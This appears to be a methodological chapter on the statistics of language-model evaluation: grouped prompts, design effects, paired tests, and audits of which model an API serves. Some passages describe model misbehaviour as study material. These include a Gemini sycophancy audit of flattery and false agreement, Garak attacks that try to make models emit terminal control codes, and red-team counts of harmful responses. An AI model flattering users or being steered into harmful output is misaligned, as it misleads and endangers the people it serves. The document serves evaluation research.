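When questions share a passage or are translations of the same problem, the evaluator can tell which ones belong together. Other benchmarks contain unlabelled near-duplicates, for instance because someone found one successful attack and wrote twenty variations on it. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) infer such groups from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers.

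They first measured how tightly the prompts cluster in 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, using the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clusters. It ranged from 0.61 for HarmBench's copyright prompts to 0.90 for the world history questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test. These values are weak evidence of correlated rewards, because the statistic uses only the wording of the prompts, and even unrelated questions probably never fill the embedding space evenly.

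The second step does use scores. Llewellyn and colleagues fitted a statistical model that treats the number of groups as unknown and assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success rate. They applied it to four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool for finding security weaknesses in language models, and sampled 25 responses per prompt from two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On held-out results, their statistical model's average errors were 4% to 73% smaller than those of the same model without groups.

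The method changes what the average means, because it gives equal weight to each group instead of each prompt. In one set, the attacks try to make a model output control codes that can disrupt a computer terminal. The plain average success rate was 31% against Mamba and 21% against Pythia. The rates were 26% and 24% with groups inferred from embeddings. With groups labelled by hand, they were 20% and 23%, which reversed the order of the two models. Equal weights for groups make more sense if an attacker's twenty variations reflect only how someone built the benchmark, but if they are a fair sample of what users will try, they should count twenty times.

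Several intervals became narrower after the correction, even though it reduced the number of independent samples. For Mamba and the control-code attacks, the plain 95% interval ran from 22% to 40% and the corrected one from 24% to 28%. The corrected average covers only the groups found in the benchmark, so its interval leaves out the uncertainty about which groups the benchmark included. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new kinds of attack needs to include that uncertainty, for example by calculating clustered standard errors for the inferred groups.

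### The Gemini sycophancy audit

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) audited eight variants of Google's Gemini models, from three generations, using 350 prompts designed to provoke flattery or false agreement. Each variant answered the prompts under three conditions: no extra instructions, a short instruction not to agree with false premises, and a longer reasoning procedure. The main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the eight variants. It scored each response from 1 (neutral or appropriately critical) to 5 (sycophantic), and these scores play the role of a reward model's scores here.

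The design has 350 × 8 × 3 = 8,400 combinations. Keough collected 8,830 responses, because three combinations were missing and 433 responses came from repeated runs. His main tests treated all 8,830 as independent, and he lists this violation among his limitations. Each prompt appears about 25 times and the intraclass correlation by prompt is 0.171, so the design effect is 5.15 and the effective sample size is about 1,716.

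Even this small correlation matters because the design effect multiplies it by the number of extra responses per prompt, about 24. The overall average score was 1.60, with a standard deviation of 0.99. Treating the responses as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±0.02 around this average, while using the effective sample size gives ±0.05.

Keough says that his published intervals are too narrow by a factor of √5.15, or roughly 2.3. That factor is right for the overall average but too large for some of the others. The average for one variant under one condition includes each prompt only once, apart from repeated runs, so it needs no correction for repeated prompts. The average for the two Gemini 2.0 variants without extra instructions includes each prompt twice. Since ρ can't exceed 1, the design effect can't exceed the number of responses per prompt, so the interval for this average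 is too narrow by a factor of at most √2, or about 1.4.

#### What survives at the level of prompts

The audit's central finding is that the judge's verdict on whether a model refused explains only 29% of the variance in the judge's sycophancy scores. Repeated prompts make this estimate less precise but should not bias it much. Keough's prompt-level reanalysis concerns another finding, that Gemini 2.5 was more sycophantic than the generations before and after it. Without extra instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 2.01 for Gemini 3.0. Keough originally used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all responses together and assumes they are independent. It gave a statistic of 293.57 for scores pooled over the three conditions.

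He then ran a Friedman test, which ranks the three generations within each prompt and checks whether some consistently rank higher. This test has 350 independent units if the prompts are independent. The statistic fell to 243.49, but the p-value was still about 10⁻⁵³. Counting prompts repeatedly therefore doesn't explain the difference between generations.

The rise of 0.74 points from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 also stays above zero under a rougher check. Its published 95% interval is 0.64 to 0.85. The Gemini 2.5 average includes three variants, so if their three responses to each prompt were exact copies, the interval would be √3 times too narrow. Widening it by that factor gives about 0.56 to 0.92.

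Keough states that every main effect keeps its direction in a clustered analysis, but the Friedman test is the only prompt-level significance test he reports. Some other findings are large enough to be safe. Without extra instructions, prompts that demanded praise for the user's intelligence or abilities scored an average of 3.27, compared with 2.32 for the next category, and the intervals for these two averages would not overlap even if they were 2.3 times wider. Smaller gaps are less certain. The published intervals for flawed logic (2.29) and false claims of authority (1.98) don't overlap, but they would after the same widening.

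Keough singles out one test as unreliable. The correlation between the sycophancy score and the judge's untruthfulness score rose from 0.30 in Gemini 2.0 to 0.50 in Gemini 3.0, and this test, which assumes independent samples, gave Z = 9.12 for the increase. In the worst case, all responses to a prompt within a generation would be identical, leaving 350 independent observations per generation. The same formula would then give a Z of about 3.3 and a p-value of about 0.001. The increase is probably real, but the test would fit the data poorly even if the samples were independent, because 94% of the untruthfulness scores have the lowest possible value. Over all three generations, the correlation was 0.40 across responses and 0.47 at the level of prompts.

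#### Repeated runs and related prompts

The 433 extra responses create a different problem. They came from only 136 combinations, 87 of which appear five times and so have five times the normal weight in every average. If the repeated combinations were unusual, this would bias the averages as well as the standard errors. Keough checked for this by keeping one response per combination. The average without extra instructions moved only from 2.21 to 2.22, and the rise from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 grew from 0.74 to 0.78.

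The prompts may not be independent either. Keough wrote ten examples for each of seven categories and had a language model generate the remaining 280 from them. If the generated prompts are close variations on the examples, even 350 overstates the number of independent units. The Friedman result would survive a considerable reduction in that number, but the audit includes no estimate of how related the prompts are.

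The audit's design effect is not unusual. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts. The intraclass correlation was 0.258 and the design effect 5.90, so the 2,400 responses gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. *Who Gets Named* also notes that this correction is wrong for comparisons between models that all answered the same prompts, because sharing prompts can make them more precise.

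At the other extreme, people who vote on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing two models' responses, write their own prompts and rarely repeat one. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) calculated standard errors for these votes with and without grouping by prompt. The median ratio between the two was 1.000.

### Four flagged prompts out of 328

Repeated responses also create two rates of harm that are easy to confuse. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses a result from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The evaluation used 328 held-out prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with five sampled responses to each. In four cases, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal.

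Let h(X) be the probability that a response to prompt X is harmful, and suppose that an evaluator flags a prompt if at least one of its K responses is harmful. The two rates are

Per-response rate = E[h(X)]

Per-prompt rate = E[1 − (1 − h(X))^K]

Suppose one model has a 1% chance of a harmful response on every prompt, and another always responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and never to the rest. Both have a per-response rate of 1%. With five responses per prompt, the first model gives at least one harmful response on 4.9% of prompts on average, and the second on 1%. With 100 responses, the first model's per-prompt rate rises to 63% and the second's is still 1%. Per-prompt rates are therefore comparable only if the evaluations used the same number of responses per prompt.

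For Claude 2, the observed per-prompt rate is 4/328, or 1.2%. Kaur gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, which is valid if the prompts are independent. The per-response rate is unknown because the number of harmful responses isn't in the model card. If each flagged prompt had at least one harmful response, there were between 4 and 20 among the 1,640 responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the card, one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its responses. If that means two or three out of five, the range narrows to 0.30% to 1.1%.

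Dividing the 4 by 1,640 and calculating an interval as if these were independent trials would be a mistake. The upper limit would be about 0.6%, a fifth of the correct limit for the per-prompt rate. That limit would not be valid for the per-response rate either, because the 4 is a count of prompts.

Kaur argues that the per-response rate is what matters for deployment, because users receive responses. This is true for people who ask once, but an attacker can ask the same question five times and use the worst answer, so the per-prompt rate is more informative about that threat. Developers can let readers calculate both rates by publishing the number of harmful responses to each prompt.

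Grouping also makes a sample with no harmful responses less reassuring. Suppose an evaluator collects five responses to each of 100 prompts, and the true rate of harmful responses is 1%. If every prompt carries the same risk, the chance of seeing no harmful response in 500 is 0.7%. If instead 1% of prompts always produce a harmful response and the rest never do, the chance is 37%.

Kaur recommends correcting for this with methods that model the dependence directly, such as a beta-binomial model, in which the probability of harm varies from prompt to prompt. She advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula for a proportion, because that formula requires a whole number of independent trials. In a preliminary review of nine public safety disclosures from AI developers, she found none that reported enough about the dependence between responses for readers to interpret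 the rates.

### How to analyse grouped rewards

The simplest remedy is to average the rewards within each prompt and apply the usual formula to the n averages. These averages are i.i.d. if the prompts are i.i.d. and each gets the same number of responses. With 25 cooking questions and four answers to each, the averages have a variance of 5 + 4/4 = 6 and the standard error is √(6/25), or about 0.49. Treating the 100 answers as independent would give 0.3.

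If the number of responses varies, averaging within each prompt gives every prompt equal weight, which is often what the evaluator wants. In the Gemini audit, averaging first within each combination of prompt, variant and condition would have removed the extra weight Keough gave to repeated runs. Clustered standard errors leave the original weights unchanged, so they suit a benchmark such as DROP, where the published score is an average over questions and some passages have more questions than others.

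The third remedy is to resample whole prompts. The evaluator draws n prompts at random from the n in the data, with replacement, and keeps all the responses to each prompt drawn. The evaluator then calculates the result and repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error. This also works when the standard error has no convenient formula, as with a median or the difference between the two correlations in the Gemini audit. Resampling single responses would wrongly treat them as independent. In *Who Gets Named*, doing so understated the width of some intervals by roughly a third.

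All three remedies require the evaluator to choose the right group. If a model gives five answers to each DROP question, the evaluator has to group by passage, not just average the five answers, because questions about the same passage are still correlated after averaging. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends identifying the smallest unit that the researcher sampled or manipulated independently, and reporting the number of such units along with the intraclass correlation.

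Having many responses doesn't make up for having few groups. With only a handful of groups, clustered standard errors tend to be too small, and resampling is unreliable because there are few distinct groups to draw from. Lin advises using bias-corrected methods or checking how sensitive the results are to the method. He gives no minimum number of groups, because it depends on factors such as the intraclass correlation and how much the groups differ in size.

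### More prompts or more responses

With K responses to each of n prompts, the variance of the average is

(prompt variance + response variance/K) / n

Suppose the evaluator can collect N responses in total, with no limit on the number of prompts. Then n = N/K, and the variance becomes (K · prompt variance + response variance)/N. The variance increases with K unless all prompts have the same mean reward, so collecting one response to each of N prompts is best.

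Good prompts are often expensive, however, especially if experts write them. If a new prompt costs c times as much as a response, a fixed budget gives the smallest variance when

K = √(c · response variance / prompt variance)

In the example with uniformly distributed difficulty, the response variance is twice the prompt variance. If a prompt costs 8 times as much as a response, the best number of responses per prompt, K, is √(8 × 2) = 4. A budget equal to the cost of 1,200 responses would then cover 100 prompts with four responses each, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The same budget would cover 133 prompts with one response each, with a standard error of 4.3 points, or about 43 prompts with twenty responses each, with a standard error of 4.6 points.

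The evaluator can estimate the two variances from a pilot with two responses per prompt. The covariance between the first and second rewards estimates the prompt variance, and subtracting it from the total variance gives the response variance. In the Gemini audit, ρ = 0.171, so the response variance is nearly five times the prompt variance, and repeated responses help more than in the uniform example.

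For some questions, the evaluator can remove the response variance without sampling more responses. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, Miller suggests using the model's probability for the correct letter as the score. This method doesn't work for the long responses that reward models usually score, or when the model reasons in writing before it answers.

An evaluator also needs repeated responses to learn about individual prompts. A prompt that provokes a harmful answer 10% of the time will seem safe in 90% of single trials, and the evaluator needs 29 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

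## Separate prompt draws for each model: testing which model an API serves

A two-sample test is appropriate when each model answers its own random draw of prompts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses separate draws to test which language model a company serves through its API, an interface that returns responses without showing customers the model behind it. The company can save money by quantizing the model, or storing its weights at lower precision. It can also fine-tune the model, swap it for a cheaper one, or add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks the text as machine-written.

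### The null hypothesis and the two samples

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so an auditor can run a reference copy. Let P(y|x) be the probability that the reference copy gives completion y to prompt x, and Q(y|x) the same probability for the API. The null hypothesis is that prompt and completion have the same joint distribution on both sides:

D(x) · P(y|x) = D(x) · Q(y|x) for every x and y

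Here D(x) is the probability of drawing prompt x, so the hypothesis means that P and Q agree on every prompt that D can produce. They may differ on other prompts.

The auditor collects N prompt-completion pairs from the API and another N from the reference copy. For every pair, the auditor draws a new prompt from D and samples one completion, so the API and the reference copy get separate prompt draws. In the main simulations, N is 250 and D is uniform over 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. Each prompt comes up ten times on average in each set of pairs, but the count has a standard deviation of about 3 and usually differs between the two sets.

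The pairs are independent even though prompts repeat, because the population is the list of 25 prompts and the auditor draws from the whole list for every pair. An auditor who wanted to generalise to all of Wikipedia would have to treat the completions of one prompt as a group. Gao and colleagues repeated the simulations with ten different lists to see how much the results depend on the prompts.

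### Maximum mean discrepancy

The test statistic is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. The auditor calculates it in four steps:

1. Choose a kernel, a function that measures how similar two completions are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both completions have the same token (a word or word fragment), and they give completions of different prompts a similarity of zero.
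2. Average the similarity over all pairs of completions within the reference sample, and do the same within the API sample.
3. Average the similarity over all pairs with one completion from each sample.
4. Add the two averages from step 2 and subtract twice the average from step 3.

Suppose the reference copy answers the egg question with "Boil for eight minutes" and "Boil for ten minutes", and the API answers "Simmer for ten minutes" and "Simmer for six minutes". If every word is one token, the two reference answers match in 3 positions, and so do the two API answers. The four pairs of one reference answer and one API answer match in 2, 2, 3 and 2 positions, an average of 2.25. The statistic is 3 + 3 − 2 × 2.25 = 1.5. If P and Q were equal, completions would on average be as similar across the samples as within them, and the statistic's expected value would be zero.

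This kernel, the Hamming kernel, uses only the distribution of tokens at each position. It can't distinguish a model that writes "hot soup" and "cold salad" equally often from one that writes "hot salad" and "cold soup" equally often. Gao and colleagues also tried kernels without this limitation, but those usually needed far more samples. One of them counts only identical completions, and a small sample of long texts may contain none.

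To get a p-value, the auditor needs to know how large the statistic can be by chance. Gao and colleagues mostly simulate this by drawing both samples from the reference copy 1,000 times and computing the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of simulated statistics at least as large as the observed one.

The alternative is a pooled permutation test. The auditor pools all 2N prompt-completion pairs, repeatedly splits them at random into two sets of N, and recalculates the statistic each time. Because the prompts are drawn separately for each model, all 2N pairs are i.i.d. draws from one joint distribution if the null hypothesis is true, so the real split is no more likely than any other. In a check on two models, the permutation test had about the same power as the simulation.

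### Power and the audit of commercial APIs

Tests at the 0.05 level had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking, using 250 pairs per side and completions of up to 50 tokens. The table shows how much power varied.

| Model | Power: watermark | Power: 4-bit weights | Power: 8-bit weights | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
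| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The false positive rates are close to the intended 5%, but the test rejects an 8-bit Gemma about as often as it rejects the genuine model.

APIs usually return text rather than tokens, so an audit has to compare completions character by character. This reduced the test's power to detect 4-bit weights in Llama-3 8B from 93% to 38%, but increasing the sample to 50 completions per prompt raised it to about 100%. Swaps of the whole model are easier to detect. With character comparison and ten completions per prompt, the test always detected a model from a different family, while its power to tell two Llama models apart ranged from 53% to 100%.

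Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints (combinations of a provider and a model) from nine providers in summer 2024. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine, so a test rejected an endpoint only if its p-value was below 0.01 against both. They repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half of the tests rejected it. Eleven endpoints failed: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. The failure of Amazon's Llama-3 70B is doubtful, because its rejection rate is 0.58 in the overall results but 0.32 in the results for the Wikipedia prompts, even though, according to the paper, the 70B audits used only those prompts.

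An endpoint can fail the audit without performing worse than the reference model. On 20 programming tasks, the Fireworks version of Llama-3.1 8B failed the audit but solved 68%, compared with 67% for the 32-bit reference. Groq's version also failed the audit, and it solved only 26%.

Passing is weak evidence that a model is unmodified. Under the audit's stricter rule, the power against 8-bit weights for Llama-3 8B was at most 7%. Together.ai had disclosed that it used quantization, and its endpoints passed every test. (Liang is a co-founder of the company, which the paper declares as a conflict of interest.)

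The test also assumes that the API samples a new completion for every request. Fireworks had disclosed semantic caching, which normally means reusing a stored response when a similar prompt arrives. If a cache returned the same completion several times, the API sample would contain copies instead of independent draws, and the test could reject even if the completions came from the right model.

### Later auditing methods

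A dishonest provider could easily recognise an audit that repeats the same 25 prompts and route those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses ordinary user queries and sends each one to the API only once. The reference copy answers each prompt many times, typically 100. The auditor scores every response based on how highly the reference copy ranked each of its tokens among the possible next tokens, then finds where the API's score falls among the reference scores.

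If the models are the same, every position is equally likely. The auditor checks this with the Cramér–von Mises test, which measures how far the positions from all prompts depart from a uniform distribution. Using the same prompts for both models causes no problem because the auditor compares each response only with responses to the same prompt. An unusually easy prompt raises all the scores together and leaves the expected position unchanged. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, this test had more power than MMD for the same number of API calls.

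*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that an audit can flag an unchanged model because the provider uses a different system prompt (standing instructions to the model) or different sampling settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) changes the null hypothesis to cover the whole range of legitimate ways to serve a model. All 26 honest endpoints passed its test, and a few hundred requests were enough to detect a provider that replaced 10% of responses. *KBF* (2026) describes a simpler test, which compares the API's answers with stored reference answers using a binomial test with an error bound calibrated in advance.

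*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) deals with providers that switch models mid-conversation. Earlier turns affect later responses, so its rank test compares responses given after the same conversation history. The test detected 81% of substitutions among closed models.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) matches the random numbers as well as the prompts. An auditor who knows the prompt and the seed can rerun the model and expect nearly the same text. More than 98% of tokens matched, and the rest differed because of rounding in the hardware. With 300 tokens, the test scored a 4-bit model as more suspicious than a correctly served one over 99.9% of the time. The method requires the provider to use a known seed, or the auditor to request greedy decoding.

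### Reward models and two-sample tests

An auditor can also replace the text comparison with a reward model. As in the HC-RLHF safety test, a fixed reward model turns i.i.d. pairs into i.i.d. rewards. The reference pairs are also independent of the API pairs, so the result is two independent i.i.d. lists, and the standard two-sample tests keep their usual justification:

- Welch's t-test compares the average rewards, using the two-sample standard error with separate variances.
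- The Mann–Whitney test checks whether a reward from one list tends to be higher than a reward from the other.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap, at any reward level, between the shares of the two lists at or below that level.

If P and Q are equal, the reward distributions must be equal too, so a difference in reward distributions is evidence that the models differ. Equal reward distributions don't show that the models are the same, because two models can write quite different text and get the same rewards. Gao and colleagues make the same point about testing only whether answers are correct.

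An evaluator with one batch of i.i.d. prompts can create separate draws by dividing the batch between the models. In *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts*, Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2021) split records of an old policy's actions and rewards in this way. They keep one half as it is and resample the other so that actions favoured by a new policy appear more often. They can then compare the two policies' reward distributions with a two-sample test, without running the new policy. Their guarantee requires the resampled set to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of records, so the set has to be small.

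### Sending both models the same prompts

Now suppose the auditor sends the same prompts to both models. If the models are identical, the two completions of each prompt are still i.i.d. given that prompt. But the pooled permutation test is no longer justified, because the real split gives both sides the same prompts, while most shuffled splits give one side more completions of some prompts than the other.

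An example with two prompts shows the problem. Suppose models A and B are both the cooking assistant, which scores 10 or 6 on the egg question and 4 or 0 on the fish stew question. By chance, A scores 10 and 4 and B scores 6 and 0, so their averages differ by 7 − 3 = 4. There are six ways to assign two of the four scores to A.

| Scores given to A | A's average minus B's | Same prompts on both sides? |
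|---|---|---|
| 10 and 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 10 and 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 6 and 4 | 0 | Yes |
| 6 and 0 | −4 | Yes |
| 10 and 6 (both egg) | 6 | No |
| 4 and 0 (both stew) | −6 | No |

With the same prompts on both sides, two identical assistants can never differ by more than 4. But the shuffle also includes differences of 6, which occur only when one side gets both egg answers. Including these impossible splits makes the observed difference look less unusual than it is.

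The effect is large in bigger samples. Suppose each model answers each of the two questions 50 times. The response variance is 4 and the prompt variance is 9, since the prompt-level means are 8 and 2. The real difference between the models' averages varies only with the responses, so its standard deviation is √(2 × 4/100), or about 0.28. The shuffled differences also include the prompt variance, so their standard deviation is √(2 × 13/100), or about 0.51. At the 0.05 level, the pooled test then rejects identical models only about 0.04% of the time. If one model were a point better on both questions, the pooled test would detect the difference about half the time.

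The test is conservative because shuffling adds back the prompt variance that sharing the prompts had removed. The average rewards would not show this effect if all prompts had the same mean reward.

The auditor can restore an exact test by swapping completions only within a prompt. If the models are identical, A's and B's completions of the same prompt are interchangeable, so every pattern of swaps is equally likely. With n prompts and one completion per model for each prompt, there are 2ⁿ patterns, and the p-value is the share that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. In the example, the four patterns are the rows marked "Yes", and the p-value is 2/4. A two-sided p-value below 0.05 requires at least six prompts, since the smallest possible p-value with six is 2/2⁶, or about 0.03.

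If each model gives several completions per prompt, the auditor can shuffle all the completions of that prompt together. In the example with 50 answers per question, this would detect the one-point difference about 93% of the time. An auditor who simulates the null distribution instead should use the same prompts for both simulated samples.

The MMD test also fails when the auditor sends each of N different prompts once to each model. Its kernel only counts similarities between completions of the same prompt, and neither model's sample contains two completions of the same prompt. The real split therefore gives the lowest value of any split, so the pooled p-value is always 1, however different the models are. Swapping the two models' completions within each prompt doesn't help, because it leaves the statistic unchanged. The auditor needs several completions per prompt or a different statistic.

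### A published test with shared prompts

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) uses Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to detect when a provider has modified a model. The tests compare features of the generated text, such as word count, sentiment and perplexity (a measure of how predictable the text is to another language model). In the main comparison, each of five OpenAI models responded 100 times to each of the same 44 prompts, which covered 20 topics for reviews, 12 for news stories and 12 for tweets.

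The usual p-value calculation allows for chance differences in the mix of prompts between the samples. Here the mix was identical, so the p-values are probably too large, especially for features that depend strongly on the prompt. Word count is probably one such feature, because tweets are normally much shorter than news stories.

This strengthens the finding that the models differ. The largest p-value in the perplexity comparisons between different models was about 4 × 10⁻²⁹⁵, and a valid test would hardly change the conclusion. Failures to reject are less informative, because the test may have missed real differences. Five comparisons of a model with itself gave p-values between 0.23 and 0.90, but five are too few to show whether the false positive rate is 5% or much lower. Shuffling texts only among those written for the same prompt would avoid the problem.

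Dima and colleagues also tested how small a change they could detect, by replacing a few per cent of one model's texts with another's. They describe the samples as independently drawn, but the results suggest that most texts appeared in both samples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two models' perplexities was 0.365, so replacing 1% of the texts should produce a distance of about 0.004. The observed distances were 0.003 and 0.004, whereas two independent samples of 22,000 texts would typically differ by about 0.008 by chance.

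If the samples shared most of their texts, nearly all the chance variation cancelled out. The reported ability to use word counts to detect a 3% change in the mixture may then not apply to a developer monitoring an API, because they would compare newly generated texts each time.

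## Two policies answering the same prompts

Sending the same prompts to two policies invalidates a pooled permutation test, but it usually makes a comparison of their average rewards more precise. Most benchmark comparisons use this design. If the prompts are i.i.d., each policy's rewards are still i.i.d., and so are the n pairs of rewards. Only the two rewards within a pair depend on each other.

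### Where the covariance comes from

Let A and B be the rewards of the two policies on a prompt X, and let μ_A(X) and μ_B(X) be their prompt-level means. The covariance has two parts:

Cov(A, B) = E[Cov(A, B | X)] + Cov(μ_A(X), μ_B(X))

The expectation on the left of the sum is zero if the policies sample their responses independently, because the two rewards are then independent given the prompt. This leaves

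Cov(A, B) = Cov(μ_A(X), μ_B(X))

The lists are therefore linked only through prompt difficulty. The same questions are hard for the cooking assistant and its rival, so the covariance of their rewards is 5, equal to the full prompt variance.

The variance of the difference can also be written as

Var(A − B) = Var(μ_A(X) − μ_B(X)) + E[Var(A | X)] + E[Var(B | X)]

The paired prompt variance, Var(μ_A(X) − μ_B(X)), measures how much the gap between the policies changes from prompt to prompt. The paired response variance is the sum of the two response variances. The rival is one point better on every question, so the paired prompt variance is zero and the remaining variance of 8 comes entirely from the responses.

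A two-sample test ignores the covariance and uses a variance of 18 instead of 8. Its standard error is 1.5 times too large, so at the 0.05 level it finds a difference between equally good assistants only about 0.3% of the time. With 50 shared questions, it detects the rival's one-point advantage about 33% of the time, compared with 71% for the paired test. It would detect the advantage 38% of the time if the assistants answered separate questions, where the two-sample test is correct.

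The two-sample test instead gives too many false positives if each policy scores well on the prompts where the other scores poorly. Suppose the rival's mean rewards on the four questions were 2, 4, 6 and 8 instead of 8, 6, 4 and 2. Both policies would average 5, but the covariance would be −5 and the true variance of the difference 28. The two-sample test would then have a false positive rate of about 12%. Miller considers a positive correlation likely even between unrelated models, but two specialised models could be an exception. The paired test is valid whether the correlation is positive or negative.

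### Miller's paired standard error

Miller recommends the paired standard error, s_diff/√n, for models that answer the same questions. A reader who has only the two published standard errors can get the same result from the correlation between the scores:

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · correlation)

This is why he asks developers to publish the correlation, along with the difference and its paired standard error. In one of his hypothetical comparisons, two models each have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points on a maths benchmark, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference is 0.99 points without pairing and 0.7 points with it.

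Miller's worked example contains an arithmetic error. Both models' scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 with no response variance, and their correlation is again 0.5. Each variance is 1/12, so the unpaired variance of the difference is 1/6. The covariance is 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/24, so the paired variance is 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12, a reduction of a half. Miller gives 1/9, a reduction of a third. When the two variances are equal, pairing reduces the variance by a proportion equal to the correlation, so a paired variance of 1/9 would require a correlation of 1/3.

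His estimate that 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-percentage-point difference with 80% power also uses 1/9. With a correlation of 0.5, about 727 questions would be enough.

Response variance makes pairing less useful. Suppose the uniformly distributed numbers are chances of a correct answer, and each model gives one right-or-wrong answer per question. The covariance is still 1/24, but each score now has a variance of 1/4, so the correlation between the scores is only 1/6. Pairing then reduces the variance of the difference by 17% instead of 50%. If the evaluator averages four answers per question from each model, the reduction is 33%.

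### Wang's measurements

Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models on a range of benchmarks to measure these variances in practice. The results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, show the combined effect of pairing and averaging. The figures are approximate and apply to two models that each solve about half the problems.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
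|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging alone leaves the prompt variance of both models, and pairing alone leaves their response variance, so removing most of the noise requires both. In the cooking example, the unpaired variance of 18 consists of 10 from the questions and 8 from the answers. Pairing alone reduces it to 8, averaging over many answers alone reduces it to 10, and doing both reduces it to zero.

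Wang found that when each model answers each question once, the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy. This is the variance of a single model's score, so an evaluator can use one model's standard error as a rough standard error for the difference. The difference between two independent lists of scores would have twice that variance.

Wang explains this with a beta distribution of success rates across questions, in which many of the rates are close to 0% or 100%. Under this distribution, half of a model's variance comes from prompts and half from responses. If two models have the same success rate on every question, pairing removes all the prompt variance. The two response variances remain, each equal to p(1 − p)/2, and they add up to p(1 − p).

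Real models don't agree this closely, but Wang found that the paired response variance was typically larger than the paired prompt variance. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the standard error from the prompts was typically less than half the standard error from the responses.

The gap was wider for two training runs that started from the same model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, the standard error from the prompts was about a sixth of that from the responses. With one answer per task, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive versions from each run raised it to 3.5 and lowered the p-value from about 0.09 to 0.0005. However, this result applies to the average of five versions, not to any single model a developer might release.

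Developers often judge such runs by plotting the score against training steps and checking how much the curve wobbles. Every version answers the same questions, so the wobble contains no prompt variance. According to Wang, the plot is therefore a reasonable guide only if the response variance is much larger than the paired prompt variance.

If an evaluator averages K responses per prompt and calculates the variance of the differences, the result includes both the paired prompt variance and 1/K of the paired response variance. The evaluator has to subtract the second part to estimate the paired prompt variance. Otherwise, even two identical policies would appear to differ from prompt to prompt. In a test on MATH500 with K = 5, Wang's uncorrected estimates had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

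Wang used only right-or-wrong scoring and made no adjustment for grouped questions. These patterns had exceptions, such as multiple-choice benchmarks on which models were close to guessing. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all of a policy's possible responses to a prompt, averaging over several responses removes little variance. A pilot with two responses per prompt from each policy would show whether averaging is worthwhile.

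Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure for what the developer needs. Suppose model A solves every problem 10% of the time, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. B has the higher average, at 50%. But if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, a user can keep sampling from A until it has solved every problem, and Wang points out that A is then the better model. With enough answers, even a difference of one percentage point in average accuracy becomes statistically significant, so the evaluator also has to decide whether a difference that small matters.

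### One correction for an average, another for a comparison

*Who Gets Named* examines when language models name individual people. Four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, giving 20 responses per prompt. The prompts asked for professionals such as estate agents and insurance brokers, and the models named someone in 25.8% of responses. With the design effect of 5.90, the 95% interval around this rate is about 2.4 times as wide as it would be for 2,400 independent responses.

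The same kind of correction applies to comparisons between groups of prompts. In nine cases, the study paired an English prompt with an exact translation into a local language. The models named someone in 36.7% of responses to the English prompts and 15.6% of those to the translations. A test that treated all 360 responses as independent gave a p-value of about 0.000007. Correcting for a design effect of 6.49, calculated for these prompts, raised it to 0.074. A test that used only the nine differences between an English prompt and its translation gave 0.095.

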